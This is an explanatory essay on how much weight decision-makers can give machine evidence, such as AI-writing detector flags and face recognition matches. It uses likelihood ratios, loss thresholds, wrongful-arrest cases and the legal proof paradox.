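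In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, Stewart and Kukucka (2025) tested how extra information affects the choice among several candidates. They showed 149 people an image of a robber and three possible matches, all presumably innocent, and assigned the candidates "biometric confidence scores" of 98, 90 and 84 at random. On a seven-point scale, participants rated the candidate scored 98 as more similar to the robber (4.2) than the one scored 84 (3.2).

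However, the scores did not affect whom the participants picked. They chose candidates with each of the three scores about a third of the time. In a second task, with no scores, the researchers described one randomly selected candidate as having committed similar crimes, and participants picked that candidate 51% of the time. The two tasks used faces of different races, so we can't conclude from the experiment that a criminal record sways people more than a score does.

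In the task with scores, 74% of participants picked one of the three innocent men. Even if such reviewers always picked somebody when the culprit was present, a pick would have a likelihood ratio of only about 1.35 in favour of his presence. The participants had no training, and professional examiners may be more cautious. But Stewart and Kukucka cite a US government report that untrained staff at seven agencies had run nearly 60,000 face recognition searches.

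### Recording a judgement before seeing the score

One safeguard is to have the reviewer judge the item before seeing the detector's output. Stewart and Kukucka recommend this for face comparison, as part of a procedure called linear sequential unmasking. The reviewer first compares the faces without any scores or background information and records a decision, then sees the score and records any change of mind. A second examiner who does not know the first one's decision should then repeat the comparison.

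*Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task* (Hua, Hancock and Carragher, 2025) reports an experiment with 129 people that used the same order. Participants saw 78 pairs of faces, for two, five or ten seconds each, and decided whether the two faces belonged to the same person. After each decision, they saw the verdict of a simulated face recognition system and gave a final answer. The researchers had told them, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

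Seeing the verdict raised average accuracy from 65.3% to 78.9%, still well below the system's own accuracy. On the six pairs the system got wrong, seeing the verdict made people less accurate. Participants changed 138 of 774 answers to those pairs from right to wrong. They did so in 33% of cases where their first answer had been a guess and 7% where they had been certain.

Recording a judgement first therefore preserves an answer that the machine could not have influenced, though it does not stop people from being swayed afterwards. A panel that wants to count the reviewer as separate evidence should use that first answer. The final answer already includes the machine's verdict, so multiplying its ratio by the detector's would count that verdict twice. Hua and colleagues cite earlier research in which combining separate human and machine decisions by a formula did better than either alone.

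Human reviewers can influence one another too. *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* describes a study in which pairs who matched faces together did no better than their better member, or did worse than expected if their errors had been independent. Colleagues who check an essay should therefore write down their views before discussing it.

An instructor could likewise read an essay and note any concerns before opening the detector's report. For a stricter test, the instructor could mix the essay with others known to be human-written and ask a colleague which ones look suspicious. Stewart and Kukucka suggest the equivalent for face searches, adding people who cannot have committed the crime to the list of candidates. A reviewer who picks one of them has clearly made a mistake.

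### Robert Dillon's photo lineup

Police had a "93% match" from face recognition for Robert Dillon and a witness who wrote that she was "100%" sure, according to police records quoted in the ACLU of Florida's *Complaint* (2026). The witness, the restaurant's manager, picked Dillon from six photographs that an officer showed her in January 2024, two months after the attempted luring. The warrant application described him as "the same subject" that face recognition had identified, which made the lineup look like a second, separate identification.

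The lineup identification depended on the software's match, because the software had chosen Dillon for his resemblance to the man in the footage. According to the complaint, the police then chose the other five photographs to resemble Dillon. Even if he was innocent, he was likely to be the person in the lineup who looked most like the culprit. Suppose, using invented percentages, that a witness picks the culprit 60% of the time when he is in the lineup, and picks an innocent suspect 5% of the time if police found that suspect through a parking ticket. She is then 12 times as likely to pick the suspect if he is the culprit as if he is innocent. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike found by software, and she picks him 40% of the time, the ratio is 1.5. In a lineup experiment by Argueta and colleagues, better lookalikes attracted more mistaken choices, which supports this reasoning.

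The police also had evidence that did not depend on Dillon's face. The manager had told the investigating officer that the man was a regular customer, but Dillon lived more than 300 miles away. The licence plate search also found no sign of his vehicles in the county. This was weaker evidence than a sighting elsewhere, because the plate readers could have missed him or he could have travelled in another car. If the readers would have recorded his vehicle 60% of the time had he been there, the lack of a record has a likelihood ratio of 0.4. Together with the distance, it was still a good reason to doubt the match.

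Some of this account remains in dispute. Dillon's lawyers allege in the complaint that the officer deliberately omitted the plate search, the manager's remark about a regular customer and Dillon's denial from the warrant application. They also allege, "upon information and belief", that police never requested the restaurant's mobile ordering records or looked at older footage of the regular customer. These allegations are not court findings. The prosecutors' decision to drop the charges is a matter of record.

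The department's written policy already called face recognition results "strictly investigative leads" and required officers to make their own identification. But according to the complaint, the policy did not explain what counted as adequate corroboration. An officer could therefore believe that showing the software's candidate to a witness met the requirement.

### Jason Killinger's driving licence

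Police in Reno, Nevada, had a much better check and disregarded it. Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police* describes how security staff at the Peppermill casino stopped Jason Killinger in September 2023, after the casino's software matched him to a man banned for falling asleep there. Killinger was carrying several identity documents, including a Nevada driving licence with his photograph and a different name from the banned man's.

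The officer, Richard Jager, phoned his supervisor, who told him to arrest Killinger so that they could identify him by his fingerprints. Jager replied that he suspected Killinger of conspiring with someone at the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. That theory explained away the licence, so the licence could no longer serve as a check on the match. Checking documents can correct a mistaken match only if the investigator would let them overrule it.

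Fingerprints cleared Killinger. They were a good independent check because looking alike does not give two people similar fingerprints. But the police used them only after arresting him, and he spent several hours in handcuffs.

This case rests much more on an admission. According to Killinger's amended complaint, Jager testified in January 2026 that he took full responsibility and that the arrest should never have happened. He also testified that an arrest based on face recognition required corroboration and that there was none. The judge in Alain Vizcay Osorio's case later wrote something close to this. Killinger also claims that Reno police have made thousands of unlawful arrests this way because the city failed to train them, but that is still an allegation. The casino has settled with him.

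### Why the known arrests give no error rate

ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (June 2026) counted Dillon among 15 people whom US police are known to have wrongly arrested because of a false face match. This count can't show whether such mistakes are rare or common, because nobody knows how many face searches US police have run or how many led to an arrest. The Florida system in Dillon's case handles more than 8,000 searches a month by itself, according to the complaint.

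The count of 15 is also a minimum, because police do not always disclose that they used face recognition, and an innocent person may never find out. Maryland's arrest of Kimberlee Williams in 2021 became public only in April 2026, and the application for charges did not mention the software.

The known cases help show how a false match can get past the checks. According to the complaint, a witness picked the software's lookalike from a photo lineup in more than half of them. Lineups have therefore failed repeatedly as a check, but that share is not their failure rate, because a case in which the witness rejected the lookalike would probably never have led to an arrest.

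### Which checks to look for first

The best place to start is evidence unrelated to what the detector measured. The table lists common checks roughly from most to least independent.

| Check | How its errors could overlap with the detector's |
|---|---|
| Location evidence, such as licence plate, phone or travel records | Very little, since looking like the culprit does not change where a person was |
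| Payment and account records | Very little, if police did not choose the records to fit the match |
| Drafts and the document's version history | Very little, since formulaic prose does not erase an essay's earlier versions |
| Oral questioning about the essay | Somewhat, since a second-language student may write predictably and also speak hesitantly |
| An experienced reader who has not seen the score | More, since formulaic human writing can mislead both |
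| A detector that works differently | Often more, since both assess the same text and may find the same essays difficult |
| Another detector from the same company | Probably more still, since the two may share data and methods |
| A witness or reviewer who has seen the machine's candidate or verdict | A great deal, since the result partly repeats the machine's |

Oral questioning can be more independent if the examiner does not know the score, asks about the argument and sources, and allows for nerves and language ability. Drafts have the further advantage of showing how the student produced the essay, which is what the accusation is about, while another detector can assess only the finished text.

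An independent check can still be weak. Suppose 90% of honest students in a course can produce a full version history, compared with 20% of those who had AI write the essay. Having the history then gives a likelihood ratio of 0.22, and lacking it gives a ratio of 8. At a base rate of 2%, the probability that AI wrote a flagged essay is 28% if the student can produce a full history and 93% if not.

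Those figures hold only if students had a reason to keep their drafts. If the course never asked for drafts and only half of the honest students can produce a history, the lack of one has a ratio of 1.6, and the probability is 74%. A university that wants to rely on drafts should therefore tell students, before they start writing, to keep them.

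## How sure must a decision-maker be before acting?

Suppose a panel considers a detector's flag along with everything else it knows and decides there is an 80% chance that a student broke the rules. Whether it should punish the student depends on how bad each possible mistake would be. An innocent student might lose a degree, while a guilty one might keep a mark they did not earn.

### The decision threshold

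Write p for the probability that the student is guilty, W for the loss from wrongly punishing and M for the loss from wrongly letting the student off. (Each loss is how much worse the mistake is than the right decision about the same student.) Punishing is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected loss is (1 − p) × W. The expected loss of doing nothing is p × M. Punishing is the better choice when its expected loss is smaller, which rearranges to

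p > W / (W + M)

John Kaplan, an American law professor, applied this rule to trials in a 1968 article. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13: Kaplan, "Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process"* explains that a juror who wants the truth can still make two kinds of mistake, and may think one much worse than the other. The threshold is 50% if both mistakes are equally bad, and 10/11, or about 91%, if punishing an innocent student is ten times as bad as letting a guilty one off.

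The rule is to act when the odds of guilt exceed W / M. Dividing W / M by the prior odds gives the likelihood ratio that the evidence must exceed. With a loss ratio of ten, this threshold is 10 / 0.25 = 40 at a base rate of 20% and 10 × 49 = 490 at a base rate of 2%. The running example's ratio of 85 is enough at 20% but far too low at 2%, and a flag alone is enough only if the base rate is above about 10.5%. Two panels with the same detector and the same view of the harms can therefore rightly reach different decisions about similar essays if their base rates differ.

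### Blackstone's ratio

The figure of ten comes from the English jurist William Blackstone, who wrote in 1769 that "it is better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". O'Toole (2015), in *Investigate quote?*, pairs this with a fifteenth-century remark by John Fortescue, who preferred to let twenty guilty men escape death. Treated as loss ratios, Fortescue's twenty gives a threshold of 95% and Benjamin Franklin's later figure of a hundred gives 99%. Nicita and Rizzolli (2014), in *In dubio pro reo*, mention even higher proposals.

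Blackstone was counting mistakes, however, and a 91% threshold need not produce ten wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction. DeKay (1996), in *The Difference between Blackstone-Like Error Ratios and Probabilistic Standards of Proof*, shows that it can produce any ratio, depending on how many defendants are guilty and how well juries tell them apart from the innocent. The ratio varies in the same way for detectors. At a base rate of 20%, punishing every student flagged in the running example would miss 3.75 guilty students for each innocent one punished. If the detection rate rose from 85% to 99%, there would be four wrongful punishments for each guilty student missed, even though the number of innocent students punished would stay the same. DeKay concludes that decision-makers should not aim for a particular ratio of mistakes. Ten to one makes more sense as a judgement that a wrongful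 conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal.

The number is open to dispute even as a judgement about harm. *The Consequences of Error in Criminal Justice* (2015) argues that Blackstone's principle became prominent largely because death was the only penalty for many crimes, and that this history gives no compelling reason to keep it. Wrongly failing an essay does much less harm than wrongly hanging someone, but letting a cheat off also does less harm than freeing a murderer, so the ratio need not be lower. The examples below still use ten.

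### When another check is worth its cost

At a base rate of 2%, a flagged student has a 63% probability of being guilty, which is below the threshold. The panel can drop the case or look for more evidence. Suppose an examiner questions flagged students about their essays, and 82% of the guilty students and 10% of the innocent ones fail. Suppose also that the examiner's errors are unrelated to the detector's.

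The odds after the flag are 1.73. Failing has a likelihood ratio of 8.2, which raises the odds to 14.2, a probability of 93%. Passing has a ratio of 0.18 / 0.90 = 0.2, which lowers them to 0.35, or 26%. The panel would therefore punish a student who fails and drop the case against one who passes.

The next table compares three policies for 1,000 flagged students, of whom 634 are guilty. Letting a guilty student off counts as a loss of 1, and punishing an innocent student counts as a loss of 10.

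| Policy | Guilty students punished | Innocent students punished | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Punish everyone flagged | 634 | 366 | about 3,660 |
| Punish nobody | 0 | 0 | 634 |
| Punish those who fail the oral check | 520 | 37 | about 480 |

Without the oral check, the best policy is to punish nobody. The check reduces the total loss by about 154, or 0.15 per student, so it is worth doing if the examiner's time, the delay and the student's stress are together less than 15% as bad as letting one guilty student off. But it also leads to 37 wrongful punishments. A university that would rather punish nobody than accept these must think a wrongful punishment is more than 14 times as bad as letting a guilty student off.

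The panel should keep checking even after the probability of guilt reaches the threshold for punishment, because new evidence can change the decision. At a base rate of 20%, a flag raises the probability to 95.5%, but if the student then passes the oral check, it drops to 81% and the panel should not punish them. The check reduces the expected loss by 0.23 per student here, more than it did when the panel was less sure.

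A check is useful only if its result could change the decision. Starting from 63%, a result that counts against the student needs a likelihood ratio of at least 5.8 to raise the probability to 91%. A colleague's opinion with a ratio of only 1.4 would not stop the panel from dropping the case, although several weak checks together might. A good check can also become useless if it tends to be wrong about the same students as the detector. If this overlap means that 20% of innocent flagged students fail the questioning, failing raises the probability to only 88%, which is still below 91%.

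Delay does little harm when the situation isn't getting worse. A university can usually hold back a mark for a week. Police looking for someone who may attack again have more reason to hurry. But in Robert Dillon's case, about eight months passed between the face match and the arrest, so a few more days of checking would have made little difference.

### Evidential weight

Two students can each have a 93% probability of guilt after very different investigations. In the first case, the panel has a flag and a failed oral check, but nobody has opened the essay's version history. In the second, the panel has also read the version history, the student's notes and some earlier essays. Some of this evidence pointed towards guilt and some away from it, and the probability ended up back at 93%.

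In 1921, the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, which is how strongly it favours one side, from its weight, which is how much relevant evidence there is. The second student's case has the same balance as the first but more weight.

Weight matters partly because the probability of guilt can change more after a thin investigation. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 90% of honest students and 20% of guilty ones can produce a full version history. Opening the first student's file would move the probability from 93% to 76% if it contains a full history, or to 99% if it doesn't. At 76% the panel should not punish, so it has a good reason to open the file before deciding.

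Dale Nance's book *The Burdens of Proof* (2016) argues that legal decisions should depend on both balance and weight. According to the review *The Burden's of Proof* (2016), Nance has fact-finders judge the balance and the court manage the weight. A university could divide the work similarly by requiring investigators to ask for drafts and interview the student before any panel considers a penalty, even if the evidence already looks bad enough.

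Sometimes the missing evidence no longer exists, and the panel has to decide on the little it has. Legal philosophers disagree about whether it may punish someone on a high probability alone.

### When the error rate is uncertain

All these probabilities depend on a false positive rate of 1%, which is estimated from tests. A simple precaution is to repeat the calculation with the upper bound of that rate's 95% interval, as done here for the earlier tests of 500 and 10,000 human-written texts.

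| False positive rate used | Flag alone, base rate 20% | Flag and failed oral check, base rate 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (measured) | 95.5% | 93.4% |
| 1.2% (upper bound from 10,000 texts) | 94.7% | 92.2% |
| 2.3% (upper bound from 500 texts) | 90.2% | 86.1% |

Both cases stay above 91% with the larger test but fall below it with the smaller one, so the decision depends on how much the panel trusts a test of 500 texts.

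Using the upper bound is deliberately cautious. The expected-loss rule itself uses the average of the plausible error rates, weighted by their probability. If the panel initially treated all possible rates as equally likely, 5 false flags in 500 would give an average of about 1.2%, and both cases would pass. A loss ratio of ten already makes the panel cautious about punishing the innocent, so always using the upper bound as well adds a second margin of safety that nobody has justified.

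The upper bound is more useful for checking whether the uncertainty affects the decision. If the panel would make the same decision at both rates, it need not worry about the size of the test. Otherwise, the university has a reason to test the detector on more texts or choose a milder response. Neither calculation accounts for distribution shift.

### Relying on a machine as a decision

A panel can believe a detector is probably right and still be justified in not relying on it. Biedermann and Lau, in *Decisionalizing the problem of reliance on expert and machine evidence* (2024), argue that relying on a machine's output is a decision with its own losses, separate from believing the output and from reaching the final verdict. For example, a court can take account of a report that a defendant's fingerprint is on a weapon without deciding that the defendant is the murderer.

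In Biedermann and Lau's model, the decision-maker already has the output and must choose whether to use it. Deciding whether to hold an oral check is a different problem. In a textbook version of that problem, an oil prospector decides whether to pay for a seismic test before drilling.

They give the largest loss, 1, to relying on output that wrongly incriminates someone. They give a smaller loss to ignoring correct incriminating output, 0.1 in one example. In that example, the prior odds are even, and the machine's output supports the accusation in 90% of cases where it is true and 20% of cases where it is false. Incriminating output therefore has an 82% chance of being right. Ignoring it is still the better choice, because the expected loss is 0.82 × 0.1 = 0.08, compared with 0.18 × 1 = 0.18 for relying on it.

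Biedermann and Lau reverse the order for output that favours the accused, so the worst mistake is to ignore correct output. A panel can therefore reasonably demand less certainty before relying on a result that clears a student than on one that incriminates them.

Biedermann and Lau show that a decision-maker who ignores probabilities and simply avoids the worst possible outcome will always reject incriminating output and always accept exculpatory output, however accurate the machine. Anyone who ever relies on incriminating output accepts some chance of the worst outcome, and needs a probability to judge whether that chance is small enough.

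An error rate cannot settle how sure a decision-maker must be, because it doesn't measure how harmful an error would be. Biedermann and Lau also call the rates from standard validation studies "at best a crude proxy" for the accuracy of one output in a serious case. They add that the person who decides to rely on a machine may not be the one who suffers if it is wrong. When a misconduct panel relies on a detector, the panel is usually not the one harmed by an error.

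A panel that decides whether to rely on a flag as a separate step can go wrong by deciding too early. Suppose it discards the flag because the probability of 63% is below the 91% threshold, and then considers the failed oral check alone. The probability is now only 14%, although the flag and the failed check together give 93%. Biedermann and Lau's calculation uses everything the decision-maker knows at the time, so the panel should gather the other evidence first.

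Under their rule, a decision-maker should also rely on a flag from a detector that is no better than chance if other evidence already puts the probability of guilt above 91%. They acknowledge this odd consequence. The other evidence makes the accusation safe enough to accept, but the detector contributes nothing to it.

### Disagreement about the losses

One objection is that nobody can say how much worse one mistake is than the other. Connolly (1987), in *Decision Theory, Reasonable Doubt, and the Utility of Erroneous Acquittals*, reports that jurors' thresholds vary significantly with how researchers ask for them. Some researchers ask jurors directly how certain they must be to convict. Others ask jurors to put a value on each of the four possible outcomes, then calculate the threshold from those values. Connolly attributes the difference to people being unclear about which mistake is more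 serious.

Small changes in those values have large effects on the threshold. Suppose a panel member gives both correct decisions a value of 1 and a wrongful punishment a value of 0. The threshold is then 91% if letting a guilty student off gets 0.9, and 67% if it gets 0.5.

But a panel often does not need to agree on an exact loss ratio. At a base rate of 20%, the odds of guilt after a flag are about 21 to 1, so members who favour any ratio from 5 to 20 would all punish. At a base rate of 2%, the odds are 1.7 to 1, and none of them would. Their disagreement matters only when the odds fall between 5 and 20. Any threshold for punishment implies a loss ratio, even if the panel never discusses one. For example, a university that punishes whenever guilt is more likely than not treats punishing an innocent student and clearing a guilty one as equally bad.

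More worryingly, decision-makers may adjust the losses to suit the person in front of them. If a defendant seems likely to offend again, an acquittal looks more harmful and the threshold for conviction falls. The MIT notes point out that Kaplan nevertheless approved of keeping criminal records from jurors, which seems inconsistent with the rule. They add that a case-by-case calculation could even support convicting someone known to be innocent.

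The usual remedy is to set the standard in advance. DeKay quotes the US Supreme Court, which held in 1982 that standards of proof reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases". A university can likewise fix a threshold for each penalty before it knows who the students are.

### Putting a number on reasonable doubt

Courts have resisted quantifying the criminal standard of proof, and often defining it too. Pi, Parisi and Luppi (2020) describe courts that insist "reasonable doubt" should not be defined at all. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the Nevada Supreme Court reversed a conviction for possessing marijuana and stolen property because the trial judge had tried to quantify reasonable doubt during jury selection and had also given a faulty instruction on it. The judge's figure was 7.5 on a scale of ten, according to Lexplug's summary of the case.

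Tribe (1971), in *Trial by Mathematics*, gives the best-known defence of this reluctance. A jury that convicts at a stated probability of 95% announces that it accepts a 1 in 20 risk of punishing an innocent person when it could have demanded more proof. Tribe thinks this differs morally from a system in which jurors try to be certain and sometimes fail, even if the number of mistakes is the same. He also argues that demanding certainty expresses respect for the accused.

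That argument has less force in a university. Tribe limits it to criminal trials, perhaps only serious ones, and is somewhat more hopeful about using mathematics to design rules than to decide cases. A detector also has a measured error rate, so a panel that relies on a flag knows, even if it never writes down a probability, that some flagged students are innocent.

*Legal Standards By The Numbers* (2016) surveyed 124 judges, nearly all from state trial courts, at training conferences and asked them to put numbers on legal standards. The table shows their average answer for each of five standards and the loss ratio that answer implies.

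| Standard | Judges' average | Implied loss ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion (a brief police stop) | 42% | 0.7 |
| Probable cause | 50% | 1.0 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54% | 1.2 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73% | 2.8 |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | 90% | 9.1 |

The last figure is close to Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio, and surveys from around 1970 and 1982 found nearly the same average. The judges disagreed much more about the standards for stops and arrests. Their answers for reasonable suspicion had a standard deviation of 22.5 percentage points, compared with 7 for reasonable doubt. The judges also put probable cause at almost the same level as preponderance, although it is clearly lower in law.

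The article cites an experiment with mock jurors that supports using numbers. Changing the verbal definition of the standard had no effect on verdicts, but raising a numerical standard from 51% to 71% or 91% led to more acquittals. Courts are not consistent about quantifying the standard. In 2004 the District of Columbia's appeals court overturned a robbery finding that rested on one witness whose certainty was "seven or eight" out of ten, partly because an earlier survey had found that judges require more certainty than that. The dissenting judge called trying to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

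Some judges also want the standard explained more clearly. In *Taking Beyond a Reasonable Doubt Seriously* (2019), Newman, a federal appeals judge, finds it astonishing that appellate courts discourage trial judges from explaining it. A university can avoid much of this dispute by writing its policy with numbers and explaining its decisions in plain words.

### Graded responses

A decision-maker usually has options besides punishing the student or dropping the case. Each option has its own losses and therefore its own threshold. The ratios below are illustrative, and the last column assumes a base rate of 2%.

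| Response | Loss ratio (W / M) | Probability needed | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look at drafts the university already holds | 1 to 20 | 5% | 2.5 |
| Ask the student to discuss the essay | 1 to 5 | 17% | 10 |
| Hold back the mark during an investigation | 1 to 1 | 50% | 49 |
| Fail the essay | 10 to 1 | 91% | 490 |
| Expel the student | 100 to 1 | 99% | 4,900 |

A flag with a ratio of 85 justifies the first three responses. Adding a failed oral check brings the ratio to 85 × 8.2 = 697, which is enough to fail the essay but not to expel the student. The early responses need little evidence because the university can undo them, and some produce the evidence that a later response requires.

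The same approach applies to face searches. In the earlier example of a million faces, each match had about a 9% chance of being the culprit. That is far below the average of 42% that judges gave for a brief stop, but it may be enough to justify checking where the person was that day.

Teichman (2018) describes a different framework, in which defendants receive the full penalty if the proof is very strong and a reduced one if it is weaker. The simple loss rule gives this little support. At a 63% probability of guilt, the expected loss is 3.66 for the full penalty and 0.63 for none. If half the penalty does half the harm and half the good, its expected loss is about 2.15, so imposing no penalty is still better. A reduced penalty helps only if it does disproportionately little harm to an innocent person. It may instead do disproportionately great harm, because a formal finding of misconduct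 can damage a student's prospects even when the penalty is small.

The offer of a lighter penalty can also persuade innocent people to accept blame. The MIT notes state that 95% of US criminal convictions come from plea bargains and that a defendant considering a plea cares mainly about their own chance of conviction. An innocent student who faces possible expulsion might accept a failing grade on an essay to avoid a hearing.

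A step is reversible only if the person can recover what they lost. Kimberlee Williams spent six months in jail before prosecutors dropped the charges, so an arrest can be irreversible even if it looks provisional to the police. A student whose final mark is withheld can lose a job offer. The loss ratio should reflect these effects, so the same step may need stronger evidence just before graduation than in the first year.

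Mild steps can also fall repeatedly on the same people. If a detector wrongly flags 5.5% of second-language writers' essays and 0.5% of everyone else's, innocent second-language writers will face 11 times as many interviews per essay. A university could reduce this disparity by interviewing a random sample of students whose essays the detector did not flag. This would also help it learn how often innocent students fail the interview.

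## Can a high probability alone remove reasonable doubt?

Under the expected-loss rule, any evidence that makes guilt probable enough is good enough to act on. Philosophers of law have examples in which this seems wrong, because most people refuse to find against the defendant even though the probability of guilt is above the usual threshold, often far above it. This is called the proof paradox, and it matters for detectors because a flag also gives the decision-maker a probability without reasons.

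### Gatecrashers and prisoners

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen published one of the best-known examples in 1977. A thousand people watch a rodeo, but only 499 of them paid. The organisers sue one spectator, chosen at random, for the price of admission. They issued no tickets, and nobody saw how he got in. The probability that he did not pay is 50.1%, and a civil court needs only a preponderance of the evidence. If a 50.1% probability is enough, the organisers could win against all 1,000 spectators, including the 499 who paid.

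The criminal version has a much higher probability. A hundred prisoners are exercising in a yard when 99 of them attack a guard. Security footage shows one man standing against the wall, but nobody can tell who he is. Prosecutors charge one of the hundred and have no other evidence. He is 99% likely to be guilty, well above the 90% that judges, on average, equate with proof beyond reasonable doubt. If convicting an innocent man is ten times as bad as acquitting a guilty one, convicting all hundred prisoners is as bad as 10 wrongful acquittals, while acquitting them all results in 99.

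People resist verdicts based on statistics alone, even when they accept the probabilities. In experiments that the psychologist Gary Wells published in 1992, participants agreed that a bus company had probably caused an accident, because it ran most of the local buses, but few would hold it liable. Ross writes in *Recent work on the proof paradox* that some scholars think courts also routinely reject bare statistics, though others dispute this.

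The refusal to convict on statistics alone is puzzling because courts convict on eyewitness testimony, which is often less than 99% reliable. Either testimony has something that the statistics lack, or the refusal is a mistake.

### What the statistics might lack

Judith Jarvis Thomson proposed in 1986 that evidence must have an appropriate causal connection to the defendant's act. If a witness saw a spectator climb the fence, the climb helped to cause the testimony. The shortfall in payments seems to have no such connection to this spectator, but if he did sneak in, he helped to cause it, just as a guilty prisoner helped to bring the number of attackers to 99. Thomson's account gives the intuitive answer in both examples only if such a small contribution is not an "appropriate" connection, and it is hard to explain why it isn't without another idea.

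In 2012, David Enoch, Levi Spectre and Talia Fisher proposed testing whether a court's belief in a defendant's guilt is sensitive to the truth. The belief fails the test if the court would still have held it had he been innocent. Suppose 99 of 100 prisoners took part in an attack. If one of the attackers had stayed by the wall instead, 98 would have attacked, and the court would still have thought him 98% likely to be guilty, so the statistics fail the test.

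With Cohen's exact numbers, the court's belief is sensitive to the truth, because if one of the 501 gatecrashers had paid, there would have been 500 payments, the probability would have been exactly 50%, and the organisers would have lost. With only 300 payments, the belief would not be sensitive, because one more payment would hardly change the probability. Yet nobody thinks the organisers have a better case with 499 payments than with 300, so sensitivity can't fully explain the intuition.

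Sensitivity also has a practical justification, discussed in *Bare statistical evidence and the legitimacy of software-based judicial decisions* (Schmidt, Sesing-Wagenpfeil and Köhl, 2023). Punishment is supposed to give people a reason to obey the law, but if the court convicts everyone in the yard, a prisoner gains nothing by staying out of the attack.

The causal and sensitivity accounts share the weakness that neither counts an honest but mistaken witness's testimony as the right kind of evidence. The defendant's act didn't cause the testimony, and the witness gave it even though the defendant was innocent. A court can't apply a test whose result depends on whether the defendant did it, because that is what the court is trying to decide. Enoch and colleagues reply that evidence qualifies if it is sensitive in cases where it is accurate. Schmidt and colleagues prefer an account that doesn't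 need this revision.

They adopt Martin Smith's 2018 account. Smith holds that evidence supports a claim in the way the law requires if, given that evidence, the claim's being false would need more explanation than its being true. He calls this normic support. If a clear video shows a prisoner hitting the guard but he is innocent, something must have gone wrong, such as someone tampering with the recording. If the only evidence is that 99 of 100 prisoners attacked, his innocence needs no special explanation, because one of the 100 did not attack. The same is true of a spectator who turns out to have paid. Smith's account gives the intuitive answer in both examples, and a court can apply it without already knowing the truth.

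However, it does not exclude all statistical evidence. In a lottery with 100 tickets, somebody's win needs no explanation, but the same person winning 50 years in a row would need one. Silva (2025) therefore argues in *Legal Standards of Proof* that merely statistical evidence can sometimes provide normic support and meet a standard of proof.

Sarah Moss holds that proof requires knowledge. We know that the prisoner is very likely guilty, but we do not know that he is guilty. The civil example is harder, because Moss thinks a civil court needs to know only that the defendant is probably liable, and a 50.1% probability might seem to be enough for that. She answers that the court does not know that this spectator is probably liable, because it has not ruled out that he is an exception.

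Knowledge is a demanding standard because nobody can know something false, so every conviction of an innocent person would fall short of it, however strong the evidence. Michael Blome-Tillmann therefore suggests that a court needs only a high probability that it knows the defendant is guilty. A good video can provide that probability, but the yard statistic does not make such knowledge at all probable, even though it makes guilt 99% probable. This gives the intuitive verdict, but it assumes that statistics do not give knowledge, which is close to what a sceptic about the paradox would question.

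### Convictions on DNA alone

Courts sometimes convict on what looks like statistical evidence alone. In a "cold hit", police have no suspect until a DNA trace from the crime matches a profile in a database. Schmidt and colleagues discuss the cold-hit case of Martell Chubbs, whom a California court convicted in 2016 of a 1977 murder. The DNA match was the only evidence connecting him to the crime.

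The laboratory that first analysed the trace estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that an unrelated Black person would match. A program called TrueAllele later calculated a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion, again using unrelated Black people as the comparison. For illustration, Schmidt and colleagues treat the roughly 800,000 Black men in California in 1977 as equally likely suspects.

| Likelihood ratio | Source of the figure | Probability that Chubbs was the source |
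|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | First laboratory | 1.2% |
| 10 million | Invented limit, explained below | 93% |
| 1.62 quintillion | TrueAllele | Over 99.9999999999% |

The middle row is based on the assumption that sample mix-ups falsely implicate one innocent person in ten million. Ordinary mistakes like these limit how high a DNA ratio can be, just as they do for a detector. The resulting probability of guilt is 93%, which is lower than the 99% in the prison yard. Someone who would convict on the DNA but not in the yard may therefore need a better reason than a higher probability of guilt.

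The causal and sensitivity accounts can both accept the DNA match as evidence against Chubbs. On the causal account, if Chubbs was the murderer, the murder is why his DNA was at the scene. On the sensitivity account, if he was not the murderer, the trace would have come from somebody else and almost certainly would not have matched him. Smith's account has more trouble with DNA matches, because random matches sometimes happen and need no special explanation. Ross reports Marcello Di Bello's worry that Smith's account would exclude fingerprint evidence for the same reason.

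Schmidt and colleagues argue that if a claim is the best explanation of the evidence, the evidence gives it normic support. A single chain of events, in which Chubbs left the DNA, explains the match, while the alternative requires a second man, a second chain of events and an enormous coincidence. But the size of the coincidence depends on how many other men would match. At the first laboratory's rate, about 80 others in the pool would, so a coincidence would be unsurprising. The explanation is good only because the probability is so high, so it looks more like a consequence of probability than an alternative to it.

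### The case for relying on probability

Legal probabilism is the view that standards of proof are thresholds of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* describes the proof paradox as a key challenge to it. Brian Hedden and Mark Colyvan, who defended the view in 2019, describe the refusal to convict on a high probability alone as an intuition and suggest that such convictions may involve no problem in principle. *Statistical Evidence* (2022), a law-review article, also argues that there is no basis for considering statistics insufficient.

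Their best argument is that relying on testimony can convict more innocent people. Suppose witnesses who identify an attacker are right 95% of the time. A court that convicts 100 prisoners on such testimony convicts about five innocent people, while a court that convicts all 100 on the yard statistic convicts one. It is hard to justify the four additional wrongful convictions by saying that testimony treats defendants as individuals.

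The intuition may also come from thinking about real investigations. In a prison, somebody would look for injuries and torn clothes and question the guards, so a prosecutor who brought only a head count would seem to be hiding something or not to have tried. On this view, people are reacting to a lack of evidential weight, even though in the example no other evidence exists. This explanation seems right for the gatecrasher case, since the organisers could easily have issued tickets. It does not fully explain why DNA evidence seems different, because a cold hit can rest on an equally thin investigation.

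Some positions keep probability thresholds but reject verdicts based on statistics alone. Ross points out that a court could exclude bare statistics under a separate rule and still judge the remaining evidence by its probability. Lee-Stronach (2023) builds Thomson's causal requirement into the calculation in *Just probabilities*. The relevant probability must then come from a causal model of the case, which takes more than statistics to construct.

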